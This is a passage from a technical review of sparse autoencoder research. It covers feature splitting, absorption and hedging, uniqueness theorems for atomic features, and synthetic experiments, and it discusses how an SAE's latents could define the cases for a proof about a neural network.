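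An example in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) has exactly two features. The data are two clouds of random points in 100 dimensions, centred on opposite points. Shi and colleagues report that a dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed latents has a lower total loss than the best dictionary of two for every penalty weight up to about 7. The additional latents help reconstruct the random scatter around the centres. That scatter would matter to a proof's error allowance, but the count of 1,000 latents gives no information about the two features that generated the data.

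The number of latents needed to reach the lowest loss can still be much smaller than the number of inputs. Dorrell shows that it depends on how many rays the inputs lie on, where a ray is a straight line running outwards from the decoder's offset c. Inputs on the same ray can share a latent because they differ only in strength. Inputs within a distance λ of c need no latent, because the penalty for encoding them would outweigh the improvement in reconstruction. When λ is very small, the best c is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the inputs.

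Some datasets have so few rays that splitting stops at a number of latents fixed by the data. If all the activations lie on a line, two latents are enough however wide the dictionary is. Dorrell also trained a dictionary of 30 latents on points arranged in a cross, and only four latents, one for each arm, became active.

In the "short" and "sun" example, the inputs lie on two rays, one along u and one along u + v, and full absorption gives each ray its own latent. If most inputs contain neither feature, c is at zero, and Dorrell's result implies that full absorption is a global optimum when the penalty is small. For this simple dataset, the result supplies the step missing from the derivation by Chanin and colleagues.

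The number of rays grows quickly when features combine at different strengths. Suppose two independent features can each have a strength of 1, 2 or 3. They can occur together in seven different proportions, and each can also occur alone, so they produce nine rays. In a language model, where strengths vary continuously and dozens of features are active at once, two tokens will rarely lie on exactly the same ray unless the texts leading up to them are identical.

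The exemption for inputs near c is unlikely to help much. In the GPT-2 small SAE that Dorrell tested, which has 24,576 latents, the training settings make λ about 3% of a token's distance from the average activation. Dorrell's test for whether splitting has finished is that no input's reconstruction error exceeds λ. The SAE leaves 14% of the variance unexplained, so a typical error is about 37% of a token's distance from the average, or about twelve times λ. By this test, more latents would still lower the loss.

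For a proof about a dataset of T tokens, the limit of splitting is therefore close to T latents, with one active on each token. There would be about T activation patterns, and no two latents would be active together. Checking each latent once could give a nearly exact bound, as brute force does, but it would also take about T runs of the network, the same as brute force, and the proof would have to store and decode the encoded data as well.

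The loss does not penalise additional latents, but each one makes the proof longer. Bach and colleagues get smaller dictionaries by also penalising the sum of the squares of each latent's strengths across the dataset. The size of the dictionary then depends on the balance between the two penalties. Somebody has to choose that balance, so the number of latents would be a fact about the network only if there were a reason to prefer one setting.

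### The same dictionary on French, German and code

If the theory applies to real SAEs, their latents should satisfy the hull condition on their training data. Dorrell tested this on the GPT-2 small SAE, which was trained on layer 8 activations from OpenWebText, a collection of English web pages. About 3,700 of its latents were active on more than 0.5% of a sample of 65,024 tokens, and none of their 14 million ordered pairs violated the condition. Lowering the cut-off to 0.2% raised the totals to 8,800 latents and 77 million pairs, again without a violation.

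This test is fairly easy to pass. A single token on which the child is active without the parent can be enough, so the test mainly detects strict hierarchies. The cut-offs also exclude rare latents, probably including those for a single word, such as "short", even though these are among the most likely to be children in a hierarchy.

Violations did appear on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code, though not on English Wikipedia. For example, one latent responds to foreign words in English text, such as the name "Le Monde Diplomatique". On French text it is active so widely that some latents for English grammar are active only when it is too. On OpenWebText the two kinds of latent hardly ever coincide. The foreign-word latent was off for 2,115 of the 2,129 times that one grammar latent was active. In Python code, a latent for islands and beaches was active only together with one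 for stray spaces, although the two never occurred together in the English sample.

The hierarchies therefore come from applying the dictionary to unfamiliar data. Both tests use the same network and dictionary, but different pairs of latents are active together. The foreign-word latent and the grammar latent would seldom be active together in a proof about English text, but in a proof about French text they would be whenever the grammar latent was active. An SAE trained to the optimum on French could not contain such a pair. A case split taken from an SAE thus depends on both the network and the SAE's training data. Using it on other data could loosen a proof's bound, though it would not make the proof false.

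Dorrell also tested whether a dictionary's errors contain patterns that an optimal dictionary would have picked up. SAEs of every size passed on OpenWebText. By this measure, a dictionary of 24,576 latents carried over to code better than one of 768. The smaller dictionary had 18 latents that failed the test, the worst reaching 1.9 times the limit, while the larger had four, which exceeded the limit by 1% to 5%.

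### Real encoders and other kinds of SAE

Dorrell's results assume the best possible strengths for each input, but an ordinary SAE computes them with a single layer of weights followed by a ReLU. Such an encoder can match the ideal when no two decoder directions are less than 90 degrees apart. A space of d dimensions has room for at most 2d such directions, which is 1,536 in GPT-2 small. With a larger dictionary, an ordinary SAE generally can't produce the ideal strengths.

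This gap could stop splitting before each input has its own latent. When a reader of Till's post described the infinite limit, Till replied that a one-layer encoder probably could not keep latents from responding to similar inputs. A ReLU latent is active on everything to one side of a flat boundary, so it can single out one input only if that input lies at the outer edge of the data. A very wide SAE might still have many latents active on each token, and a proof based on it would have to deal with their interactions.

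The argument for the wide limit is also weaker for SAEs that keep a fixed number of the largest entries and have no penalty on strength. Such an SAE would reconstruct its inputs perfectly if it had a separate latent for each input, but a smaller dictionary with 20 active latents per input might do so too, and both would have zero loss. Chanin and colleagues still found absorption in simulations of these SAEs and in ones trained on the language model Llama 3.2 1B.

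Dorrell's hull condition is necessary but not sufficient, so a dictionary can satisfy it and still misrepresent the network's features. In another simulation by Chanin and colleagues, the child feature occurred without the parent feature 5% of the time, so the hierarchy was no longer strict. The parent latent still had a strength of 0.67 when both features were present, compared with 1 when the parent feature was alone.

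The dictionaries now in use are also far from the wide limit. Leask and colleagues' largest GPT-2 dictionary has about one latent for every 3,000 training tokens. At that size, the splits that lower the loss most could still follow distinctions that the network makes. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) proves, under different assumptions, that a dictionary kept both small and sparse must contain a fixed set of features.

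## Theorems that predict a stable set of features

Latents can split endlessly only if the dictionary can keep growing. But if its size and its number of active latents are both limited, other theorems show that, under suitable conditions, only one dictionary fits the data. Its latents would give the same list of cases no matter who trained the SAE.

### When a sparse description is unique

Suppose a dictionary has latents for "blue", "square" and "blue square", and the direction of the last is the sum of the other two. The activation for a blue square then has two exact descriptions, "blue" plus "square" or "blue square" alone. This happens because the three directions are linearly dependent, meaning some weighted sum of them cancels to zero. The spark of a dictionary is the size of its smallest linearly dependent set of directions, which here is 3.

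If the spark is greater than 2k, no activation has two different descriptions with at most k active latents each. Subtracting one description from the other would give a combination of at most 2k directions that sums to zero, which the condition rules out. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) gives the matching result for a single description. If it uses fewer latents than half the spark, every other description of that activation uses more. Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025) note in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* that computing the spark is NP-hard, so checking the condition directly is impractical for a dictionary with thousands of latents.

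The spark condition makes the description unique once the dictionary is given, but it does not determine which dictionary to use. In the example of three colours and three shapes, six separate latents with linearly independent directions give unique descriptions at k = 2. The nine combined latents have a spark of 4, because "blue square" plus "red circle" equals "blue circle" plus "red square". They give unique descriptions only at k = 1, but each object needs only one latent.

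A proof that the dictionary itself is unique requires a fixed dictionary size, a fixed k and sufficiently varied data. Under these conditions, Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, proved that any other dictionary that reproduces the data with k active latents matches the original, apart from the order and scale of its latents. In the simplest case, k = 1, every input is a multiple of one of m directions, no two of which are parallel. Another dictionary that reproduces these inputs needs a latent parallel to each direction, and because it has only m latents, they match the directions one to one.

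For larger k, it is enough to have k + 1 randomly drawn inputs for every possible set of k latents. With 1,536 latents and k = 20, that would be about 4 × 10⁴⁶ inputs. Smaller samples may also suffice, but this guarantee does not cover them.

Garfinkle and Hillar (2016) extended the result to noisy data and to dictionaries with somewhat more latents than features in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*. Suppose 1,600 features form a 40 × 40 grid, and each input combines the features of one row or one column. Given enough inputs, a dictionary of 1,700 latents with k = 40 must contain at least 1,500 of the original features, up to noise. The guarantee no longer holds at 3,200 latents. Any such guarantee needs some limit on size, because a dictionary with a latent for every data point would also fit the data.

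### A fixed set of atoms

Nobody knows the right size for a language model's dictionary in advance, so *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, published by Kenny Peng, Jon Kleinberg and Nikhil Garg in October 2026, compares dictionaries of different sizes. It postulates that every activation in the network is a sum of at most K directions, with nonnegative strengths, from a fixed list of M. The authors call these M features atomic.

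The directions must also be well separated. If A is the matrix of directions and v is any list of M numbers of which at most 2K are non-zero, then

‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖

for some fixed γ above zero. This is stronger than the spark condition, because combinations of up to 2K directions must not even come close to cancelling. For two directions of length 1 whose cosine is c, it requires 1 − |c| ≥ γ². With γ = 0.5, no two directions can be less than about 41 degrees apart.

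Theorem 1 also needs the inputs to be rich. Every set of K atoms must occur together, in so many proportions that no finite number of lower-dimensional subspaces contains them all. For K = 2, "blue" and "square" would have to occur together in infinitely many ratios of strength. Now take any other dictionary that reproduces every activation exactly and whose directions are also well separated:

- It cannot use fewer than K active latents on every input.
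- If it has M latents and k = K, it is the atomic dictionary in a different order.
- If it has fewer than M latents, it needs at least 2K active latents on some input.

The proof uses richness to show that any K atoms lie in the span of some k latents. Each atom is then a linear combination of latents, and the combinations for any K atoms together use at most k latents. If k is below 2K, a counting argument based on Hall's marriage theorem pairs each atom with a different latent, so the dictionary has at least M latents. With K = 20, a dictionary with even one latent fewer than M would need a k of at least 40.

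A companion theorem shows how fast the cost rises as more latents go missing. For almost every arrangement of the atoms in a space of d dimensions, an exact dictionary with M′ latents (where M′ is above d) needs

k ≥ 1 + (d − 1)(M − M′)/M

In a 768-dimensional space, a dictionary 10% too small needs at least 78 active latents on some input.

The proof for dictionaries of equal size also works for larger ones if k still equals K and the directions are still well separated. The larger dictionary would contain all M atoms and its remaining latents would never be active, so the number of latents in use would stay at M as the dictionary grew.

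However, the richness condition fails for mutually exclusive features, such as the colours "red" and "blue" in the example, because they never occur together. It also fails on every finite dataset when K is at least 2, because finitely many inputs have only finitely many proportions. Theorem 1 therefore describes a network over an unlimited range of inputs and does not apply directly to the dataset in a proof.

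### What a dictionary that is too small recovers

Real SAEs are inexact and may have far fewer latents than the network has features. Theorem 2 concerns dictionaries with m < M latents and k = K whose reconstruction error is within a constant factor of the lowest possible. Instead of richness, it assumes that exactly K atoms are active on each input, that their strengths vary smoothly, and that no atom is active nearly every time another one is. It allows mutually exclusive features.

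Let pᵢ be the share of inputs on which atom i is active, with the atoms in order from most to least common. The tail mass T(m) is the sum of these shares for all the atoms after the m-th. The dictionary is guaranteed to recover atom i if

pᵢ ≥ C × T(m)

where the constant C does not depend on m or M. Recovery means that some latent points in nearly the same direction as the atom and, above a threshold, is active on nearly the same inputs.

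The proof starts with sets of K atoms whose combinations the dictionary reconstructs well. For each such set, a single set of K latents must span nearly the same space. If two sets of atoms share only one atom, the matching sets of latents also share only one latent, which matches that atom.

A larger dictionary has a smaller tail mass, so the guaranteed atoms form a growing list, starting with the most common. How quickly the list grows depends on how the shares fall off. If pᵢ is proportional to i^(−α) with α above 1, T(m) is roughly proportional to m^(1−α)/(α − 1), and the condition becomes

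i ≤ constant × m^(1−1/α)

For α = 2, the number of guaranteed atoms grows as the square root of m. With C set to 1 for illustration, the number is 39 for a dictionary of 1,536 latents and 313 for one of 98,304. The guaranteed share of the latents therefore falls from 2.5% to 0.3%.

When α is 1, the guarantee is weaker still. With a million atoms and 100,000 latents, the tail mass is about 2.3 times the share of the most common atom, so even that atom fails the condition at C = 1. This may matter in practice because Shi and colleagues cite measurements in which token frequencies follow a power law with an exponent near 1. Atoms need not follow the same law, however. Peng and colleagues expect that a better proof would guarantee more, since their simulated SAEs recover a much larger share of the atoms than the current proof guarantees.

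The theorem predicts that dictionaries of different sizes will share a core of latents, and that dictionaries trained on different data will too, if the same atoms are common in both datasets. The paper's measurements on two text-embedding models fit both predictions. The shared core would be a set of cases that did not depend on the dictionary, but the theorem does not limit what the remaining latents might be.

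### Parents, children and the inputs that activate them

Theorem 2 excludes strict hierarchies, in which a child feature occurs only with its parent. Theorem 3 covers them under a model in which each family has a parent and two children, and exactly one child is active whenever the parent is. A dictionary of m latents has room for m/3 whole families. It recovers all three members of a family if the parent's share of the inputs is at least a constant times the tail mass of the families that do not fit.

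Here recovery concerns only the inputs on which a latent is active, because the directions are no longer unique. Let the parent have direction u and strength p, and the child direction v and strength c. Then for any number λ,

pu + cv = (p + λc)u + c(v − λu)

The right-hand side describes the same activation using a stronger parent latent and a child latent with a different direction. For "short", with p = c = 1 and λ = ½, the parent's strength is 1.5 and the child's direction is v − ½u. If λ ≥ 0, both latents are active on the same inputs as before.

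Absorption is the same identity with a negative λ. In the example from Chanin and colleagues, λ = −1 reduces the parent's strength on "short" to zero. Peng and colleagues rule out absorption by letting the child be stronger than the parent on some inputs. If p = 0.2 and c = 0.8, then λ = −½ would give the parent a strength of −0.2, which a nonnegative latent cannot have. For any negative λ, some input would make the parent's strength negative in the same way.

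A case is a set of inputs, so changing the directions in this way does not change the cases. The numbers of latents, co-active pairs and activation patterns are the same for every λ ≥ 0. Comparing the directions of two dictionaries can therefore be a misleading test of whether they supply the same cases. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) proved that, even when reconstruction is exact, two latents can have the same direction and never be active together, or have directions at right angles and be active on the same inputs in constant proportion.

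Two dictionaries with identical cases can still give different bounds, because the choice of λ can affect the interaction error. For a ReLU neuron, this error adds up every latent's contribution except the largest. Suppose a neuron responds equally to u and v. On "short", the two latents contribute 1 and 1 when λ = 0, so the error allowance is 1. When λ = 1, they contribute 2 and 0, and the allowance falls to 0. For a neuron that responds only to u, the contributions change from 1 and 0 to 2 and −1, so the allowance rises from 0 to 1.

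Many reports describe parent latents that disappear in larger dictionaries, which may seem to conflict with Theorem 3. Peng and colleagues explain the disappearance as an intermediate stage. In their example, a "pet" parent has "dog" and "cat" children. If the dictionary has one latent for this family, that latent is active on all pets. With two, the best choice is "pet and dog" and "pet and cat", so no latent covers pets in general. With three, the parent and both children can each have a latent, and the general pet latent returns.

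If every pet is a dog or a cat, the step from one latent to two is a refinement that raises the number of patterns from one to two. The step from two latents to three is a regrouping, because there are still two patterns, each now made of two active latents. This second step also requires a large enough k, since otherwise the dictionary will keep the combined latents however wide it becomes.

### Why the two sets of theorems do not conflict

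The theorems about endless splitting and those about atoms describe different optimisation problems.

| Assumption | Endless splitting | Stable set of atoms |
|---|---|---|
| Sparsity | Penalty on total strength, k free to vary | k fixed at K, no penalty on strength |
| Learned directions | No restriction | Well separated |
| Data | Any dataset | Sums of K atoms in varied combinations |
| Width | Unlimited | Limited |

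In the earlier example, an input activates two latents with strengths 3 and 4, and adding a latent along their sum lowers the strength penalty. With k fixed at 2 and no penalty, the original pair already reconstructs the input perfectly, so the new latent does not lower the loss. Under this rule, the adjustment that Dorrell used to show that strict hierarchies are unstable also no longer lowers the loss.

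Fixing k does not help if it is set too low. *C²R* proves, in a model with two latents, that limiting the number of active latents favours splitting and absorption just as the strength penalty does, because describing an input with one latent instead of two lets another latent be active. This is useful only if part of the input is still undescribed. At k = K there is room for every atom, but K is unknown, so whoever trains the SAE has to guess it.

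The splitting theorems predict a dictionary with one latent for each distinct direction in the data. Many of these latents would be almost parallel, which would violate the margin γ in the separation requirement. Ordinary SAE training does not enforce this margin, so the theorems about atoms may not apply to a trained dictionary.

The theorems about atoms depend on the postulate, which could be false, whereas the splitting theorems need no theory of how the network builds its activations. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) analyses features that fill a space of two or more dimensions instead of lying along one direction. If the strength penalty is small enough, almost any new direction within that space can lower the loss, so the dictionary achieves a lower loss by covering one feature with many latents. If a network has such features, M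 may not be well defined.

When the postulate and richness both hold, both predictions can be true of the same network. Atoms that combine in infinitely many proportions produce infinitely many rays, so a dictionary trained with the strength penalty can always split further. Richness requires this same variety of combinations, and richness makes the atomic dictionary unique.

The results also assume very different dictionary widths. Dorrell's guarantee that every local optimum is a global one requires N(N + 1)/2 latents for a dataset of N points, or about 2.1 billion for the 65,024 tokens sampled in the GPT-2 test. Theorem 2 concerns dictionaries with fewer latents than the network has atoms.

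Training may also fail to reach either optimum. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (ICLR 2026) solved for the features that a standard SAE learns from superposed activations and found that the SAE generally shrinks or loses the true features unless they are extremely sparse. Theorem 2 assumes that the SAE comes close to the lowest possible error.

### Whether two training runs give the same SAE

If a case count describes the network, retraining the SAE from a different random starting point should not change the cases. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, call an SAE nearly identifiable if independent training runs on unlimited data give approximately the same directions and the same latent values for each input, apart from order and sign. This test does not require knowing the true features.

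They first prove that agreement on the directions does not determine which latents activate. For some dictionaries, every encoder has an alternative that reconstructs the data equally well but activates different latents on some inputs. For example, if the dictionary contains "blue", "square" and "blue square", one run could describe a blue square with the first two latents and another run with the third. Both runs would have three latents but put the blue square in different cases.

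Their positive theorem adds conditions that rule this out. Both SAEs must reconstruct almost every input to within a small error, and their latents must occur in sufficiently varied combinations. The directions in the union of any two activation patterns that occur must also be nearly at right angles to one another. This condition is much easier to check than one on all possible sets of latents. The remaining disagreement between the two SAEs then shrinks to zero along with the reconstruction error.

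To move real SAEs towards these conditions, Nelson and colleagues make three changes:

- Latents can take negative values, so one latent can represent both a direction and its opposite.
- A penalty discourages overlap among the 2k latents that respond most strongly to an input.
- The encoder refines its answer in five steps instead of computing it in one.

On artificial data, the full set of changes made separate runs agree almost perfectly. Results were mixed on activations from Pythia-160M, a small language model. With k = 40, two standard SAEs shared about 23 active latents on a typical token. Allowing negative values raised this to about 31, but adding the other two changes lowered it to about 22, even though reconstruction improved. The authors attribute the remaining disagreement to the difficulty of training.

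A latent that takes negative values may also need more than one case. If it represents "hot" when positive and "cold" when negative, it covers two sets of inputs, and a proof may need a separate argument for each. More importantly, identifiability in this sense compares SAEs with the same n and k. A training method could return the same 4,096 latents every time, but a completely different set when the SAE has 8,192. The case count would then be reproducible but would still depend on the chosen size.

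### What the number of atoms would settle

If the postulate and the richness condition held, M would be a property of one layer of the network over a given range of inputs. If two people trained different SAEs on that layer and disagreed about M, at least one of them would be wrong. They could not infer M from the layer's width, because a layer can store far more features than it has neurons. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, note that for inputs with k active features, a number of neurons proportional to k log(M/k) is enough to store M features. At a fixed k, the number of features a layer can store therefore grows exponentially with its width.

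Knowing M would not be enough to determine the length of a proof. A proof that runs the network once for every pair of atoms has a pair term of M², so the earlier limit of about 17,300 latents for 300 million tokens would also apply to M. Richness guarantees that every pair of atoms occurs together on some input, so a proof about the whole range of inputs could not skip a pair because it never occurs. Counting activation patterns instead would give even more cases, because every set of K atoms occurs. A finite dataset contains far fewer patterns, but their number depends on the dataset as well as the network.

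The postulate concerns only how a layer stores atoms, but the number of cases a proof needs also depends on how the rest of the network uses them. A layer might have a separate atom for each of the ten digits while the later layers use only whether the digit is odd or even. Two cases could then be enough for a proof about the network's output.

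## Experiments where the true features are known

Nobody has a complete list of the features in a real language model to check an SAE's latents against. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) notes that this check is possible only with synthetic data. Researchers make artificial activations by adding up known directions, train an SAE on them, and compare its latents with those directions. The SAE can recover every feature exactly in small examples, but in larger ones it can reconstruct the activations almost perfectly even when its latents match hardly any of the features.

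### Four features and four latents

The derivation of absorption showed that an absorbing dictionary has a lower loss, but not that training would produce one. Chanin and colleagues tested this with four features in a space of 50 dimensions. The features' directions were at right angles to each other, and each feature had strength 1 when present. Feature 0 occurred on 25% of inputs, and features 1, 2 and 3 on 5% each. The SAE had four latents and the usual penalty on their total strength, and it trained on 100 million activations.

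When the features occurred independently, the SAE learned one latent for each, with the correct direction and the correct inputs. Chanin and colleagues then changed one thing. Feature 1 could now occur only together with feature 0, although it still occurred on 5% of inputs. The latent for feature 0 developed a hole, falling silent whenever feature 1 was present, and the latent for feature 1 took over the missing direction. A proof would read these cases from the two dictionaries:

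| Latent | Case when features are independent | Case when feature 1 implies feature 0 | Direction added in the second dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Feature 0 present (25%) | Feature 0 present without feature 1 (20%) | Feature 0 |
| 1 | Feature 1 present (5%) | Features 0 and 1 both present (5%) | Feature 0 + feature 1 |
| 2 | Feature 2 present (5%) | Feature 2 present (5%) | Feature 2 |
| 3 | Feature 3 present (5%) | Feature 3 present (5%) | Feature 3 |

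On the second dataset, a dictionary of the true features would have four latents, six co-active pairs and 12 activation patterns. The learned dictionary also has four latents and 12 patterns, but only five co-active pairs, because latents 0 and 1 are never active together.

A proof based on the learned dictionary would still be valid, and its bound might be tighter, because an input with only features 0 and 1 activates a single latent and so has no interaction error. But the learned list is a misleading description of the data. It suggests that cases 0 and 1 exclude each other, when feature 1 never occurs without feature 0.

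### One latent for a whole family

In the four-feature experiment the number of latents was fixed in advance. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, ask when a single shared latent becomes cheaper than a separate latent for each member of a family, such as apple, banana and pear. In their model, child i has the direction v + αrᵢ. The parent direction v is common to the whole family, the directions rᵢ are at right angles to v and to one another, and α sets how much the children differ. The loss is the squared reconstruction error plus λ for each active latent. If j children are present, the two ways of coding them cost

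separate children: λj

shared parent: α²j + λ

Separate latents reconstruct the input exactly but need j active latents. The parent latent needs only one but loses everything that distinguishes the children. The shared parent is therefore cheaper when

λ > α²j/(j − 1)

With α² = 0.25, the boundary is 0.5 for two children and about 0.31 for five. For one child there is no boundary, because a separate latent is always better.

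In a family of eight children, two of which are usually present, raising λ past 0.5 would replace eight cases with one without any change in the data. The single case would leave a squared error of 0.5 on an input with two children, so the proof would be shorter but would have to allow for more error.

Zhang and colleagues compared the two costs on 20,000 artificial inputs in each of 30 settings. They recorded the λ at which the parent latent became cheaper on at least half of the inputs with two or more children. This λ was within 5.3% of the formula's prediction in every setting, which mainly confirms the algebra, since the comparison assumed the same two dictionaries as the formula. As a harder test, they trained real SAEs with a fixed k instead of a penalty. In 12 of 16 settings, these SAEs switched within one active latent of the predicted point. All four failures occurred with families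 of 16 children, where the SAE kept a parent latent alongside latents for the differences between children.

The formula also doesn't cover dictionaries that contain both the parent and all the children. Because λ applies only to active latents, a dictionary with nine latents for a family of eight could use whichever code had the lower loss on each input. The boundary is therefore a better guide to when a broad latent becomes useful than to how many latents the family will end up with.

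### Too few active latents

The theorems about atoms assume that k equals the true number of active features. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) tests what happens when k is too high or too low. The experiment used 50 orthogonal features in 100 dimensions, with correlated occurrences and an average of 11 features active at a time. An SAE with 50 latents and k = 11 learned all the features exactly. With k = 18, the SAE still learned many of them, but other latents mixed several features. With k = 5, every latent was a mixture of features.

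Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built an SAE from the true features and restricted it to five active latents. Its mean squared error was 4.88, while the trained SAE, with its mixed latents, had an error of 2.73. Choosing the SAE with the lower reconstruction error would therefore mean rejecting the correct list of cases.

A two-feature example shows why mixing helps. Suppose both features have strength 1, their directions are at right angles, and only one latent may be active. When both features are present, a latent for the first leaves a squared error of 1. If its direction contains one part of the second feature for every nine parts of the first, this error falls to 0.78, but the error when the first feature occurs alone rises from 0 to about 0.01. If the two features ever occur together, a small enough amount of mixing lowers the average error.

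A low k may also explain an earlier result. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in an SAE with no strength penalty, but they had set k to 2 for data with 12 features. The frequencies they give imply an average of 2.14 features per input. Full absorption would reduce the average number of active latents to 1.90, which is within the limit. At a slightly higher k, the SAE could have represented every feature separately.

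Simulations in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* also showed that the choice of k matters, though with some room for error. *Sparse but Wrong* estimates the true k from the similarity between latents. Mixed latents share components, so they point in more similar directions, and in the simulations the average similarity was lowest at the true k. For dictionaries of 32,768 latents trained on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, this measure and a separate classification test both indicated a k of around 200, while many public SAEs have a k below 100. The measure is better at ruling out values that are clearly too low than at finding an exact optimum.

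If a k of about 200 is right, avoiding mixtures could make a proof much longer, because a token has 190 pairs of co-active latents at k = 20 but 19,900 at k = 200.

### Too few latents

The best k also depends on the size of the dictionary. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave the SAE only 25 latents for the same 50 features, its latents were least mixed near k = 7.6, the average number of the 25 most common features active on an input. Even then, the latents contained traces of features that had no latent of their own.

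Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) named this kind of mixing in *Feature Hedging*. Their simplest experiment had two features, a parent and a child, and a single latent. The parent occurred on 25% of inputs and the child on a fifth of those. The latent learned the parent direction plus about a quarter as much of the child direction. If the latent has no offsets, a short calculation shows that the best mixture has 0.24 parts child to one part parent, which lowers the average squared error from 0.050 to 0.038.

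In this example, the child never occurs without the parent, so hedging leaves the case unchanged. The latent is active on the same inputs as before, and only its direction is wrong. If the child sometimes occurs alone, a latent that contains some of the child direction can also become active on those inputs, which adds inputs without the parent to the case. If the two features tend to exclude each other, the latent acquires a negative amount of the child direction. A strong enough sparsity penalty can remove positive mixing, but it did not remove negative mixing.

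Making a dictionary smaller tends to reduce absorption, which comes from the pressure for sparsity, but it also tends to increase hedging, which comes from the reconstruction error. In SAEs with 128 to 65,536 latents trained on Gemma 2 2B, hedging fell as the dictionary grew but never reached zero.

Absorption and hedging can partly cancel. Matryoshka SAEs require the first few latents to reconstruct the input on their own, which reduces absorption but increases hedging. In an experiment with one parent and three children, giving this requirement a weight of 0.25 produced almost exactly the true features. *Feature Hedging* also shows that no single weight works for every set of features, so the list of cases also depends on the chosen weight.

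### Near-perfect reconstruction without the features

In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) carried out part of an experiment that Lionel Levine had specified in detail in a research agenda. The data contain 256 features in 64 dimensions, so their directions must overlap. The features form 128 pairs, and in a chosen fraction of the pairs one feature occurs only with the other. The plan combined 11 values of this nesting fraction with five sparsity penalties and three dictionary sizes (128, 256 and 512 latents), for a total of 165 settings, each with 20 random starting points.

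The specified training method took at least ten hours for one setting with 256 latents, so Plascencia ran only ten settings, for a total of 200 fits. A fit counted as a full recovery if every feature had its own latent with a cosine of at least 0.95, and as a merge if some latent was almost exactly a combination of two features. None of the fits was a full recovery or a merge. Only 215 of the 51,200 features in these fits, or 0.4%, had a matching latent. Yet the average reconstruction loss was never above 0.0056, roughly 0.1% of the loss from always returning zero.

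Plascencia calls this outcome the diffuse phase. Reconstruction is almost perfect, but few features are matched and far too many latents are active. In one setting without nesting, an average input contained eight features but activated about 123 of the 256 latents. The eight features form 28 pairs, while the active latents form about 7,500. If a proof required examining co-active pairs, it would therefore take far more work than the structure of the data requires. However, some of those latents may be barely active, since Plascencia counted a latent as active at any strength above 10⁻⁸.

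Doubling the dictionary from 256 to 512 latents, with the other settings fixed, raised the share of matched features from 0.1% to 3.6%. Features split only at 512 latents, in five of 20 fits. Nesting made little difference, but nested features were also rarer, so the experiment could not separate the effect of nesting from that of rarity. Training for twice as long in one setting changed almost nothing. Plascencia then tested all 165 settings with a faster, more common training method and again found no recoveries or merges in 3,300 fits. A third of those fits had only 128 latents, so they could not have recovered 256 features.

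These results concern one random set of directions and the plainest kind of SAE, with no penalty above 0.01. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested five SAE designs on a larger problem. It had 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, many of them in hierarchies, with an average of 34 present at a time. Each SAE had 4,096 latents, and its score measured how well each latent's activity matched the presence of its closest feature, with 1 as a perfect score. The best design, a Matryoshka SAE, scored about 0.88, but it reconstructed the activations poorly. Simple classifiers trained with the correct answers averaged 0.97, so the activations contained most of the information the SAEs missed.

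The design with the best reconstruction, which picks its active latents one at a time, recovered the features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the features overlap more, its reconstruction improved but its latents matched the features less well. Low reconstruction error still reduces the error a proof must allow for, but it does not show that the list of cases is correct.

### From artificial data to networks

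*SynthSAEBench* assumes that every feature is a single direction, the case SAEs are designed for, so an SAE design that fails there is unlikely to do better on a language model. Success is weaker evidence of how a design would do on a language model, because the experimenters choose the number of features, their correlations and their hierarchies without knowing the values in a real network. No later layers use the artificial activations, so these experiments also cannot show which distinctions a proof about a network's output could ignore.

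Zhang and colleagues also tested their prediction on a real model, Pythia-160M. They used families of nouns from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning, and estimated the boundary for each family. They expected a higher boundary to make a shared parent latent less likely, which would give a negative correlation. Their preregistered test, based on whether the members of a family activated the same latent, gave a correlation of +0.41. They traced much of the problem to differences in family size.

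They then developed another measure, which compares the directions of the latents with those of the parent and its children. After settling on the method, they applied it to families they had not used before and found correlations of −0.61 in layer 6 and −0.91 in layer 11. Randomly assembled families did not reproduce these results. This is evidence that the dictionaries reflect some real family structure, but every dictionary tested had 32,768 latents, so the results do not show whether the same structure would appear at another size.

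## What trained dictionaries of different sizes have in common

If the number of cases is a fact about a network, dictionaries of different sizes trained on that network should agree on at least some of the cases. Researchers comparing such dictionaries on real models find partial agreement. Many latents in a small dictionary have a close match in every larger one, but larger dictionaries also contain many latents that smaller ones lack. A latent can also keep its apparent meaning but fail to activate on inputs it should cover. Retraining a dictionary at the same size also replaces some of its latents.

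### New latents and split latents

The base64 latent that split in three suggested that a larger dictionary describes the same things in finer detail. A larger dictionary can also cover new things. Leask and colleagues point to a later study of Claude 3 Sonnet, in which a larger dictionary had latents for particular chemical elements that a smaller one did not represent.

To tell the two kinds of growth apart, Leask and colleagues developed stitching, which moves latents from one SAE into another. They add a latent from a larger SAE to a smaller one and see whether the reconstruction error falls. If it does, the latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacked, and they call it novel. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already represented that information, and the stitched one now includes it twice.

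Testing every combination of latents would take too much computation, so Leask and colleagues compared the latents' directions instead. They counted a latent in the larger dictionary as novel if its cosine similarity with every direction in the smaller one was below 0.7. Between the two smallest GPT-2 dictionaries, adding latents below this threshold tended to lower the reconstruction error, and adding those above it tended to raise it. For two Gemma Scope dictionaries, they set the threshold at 0.4.

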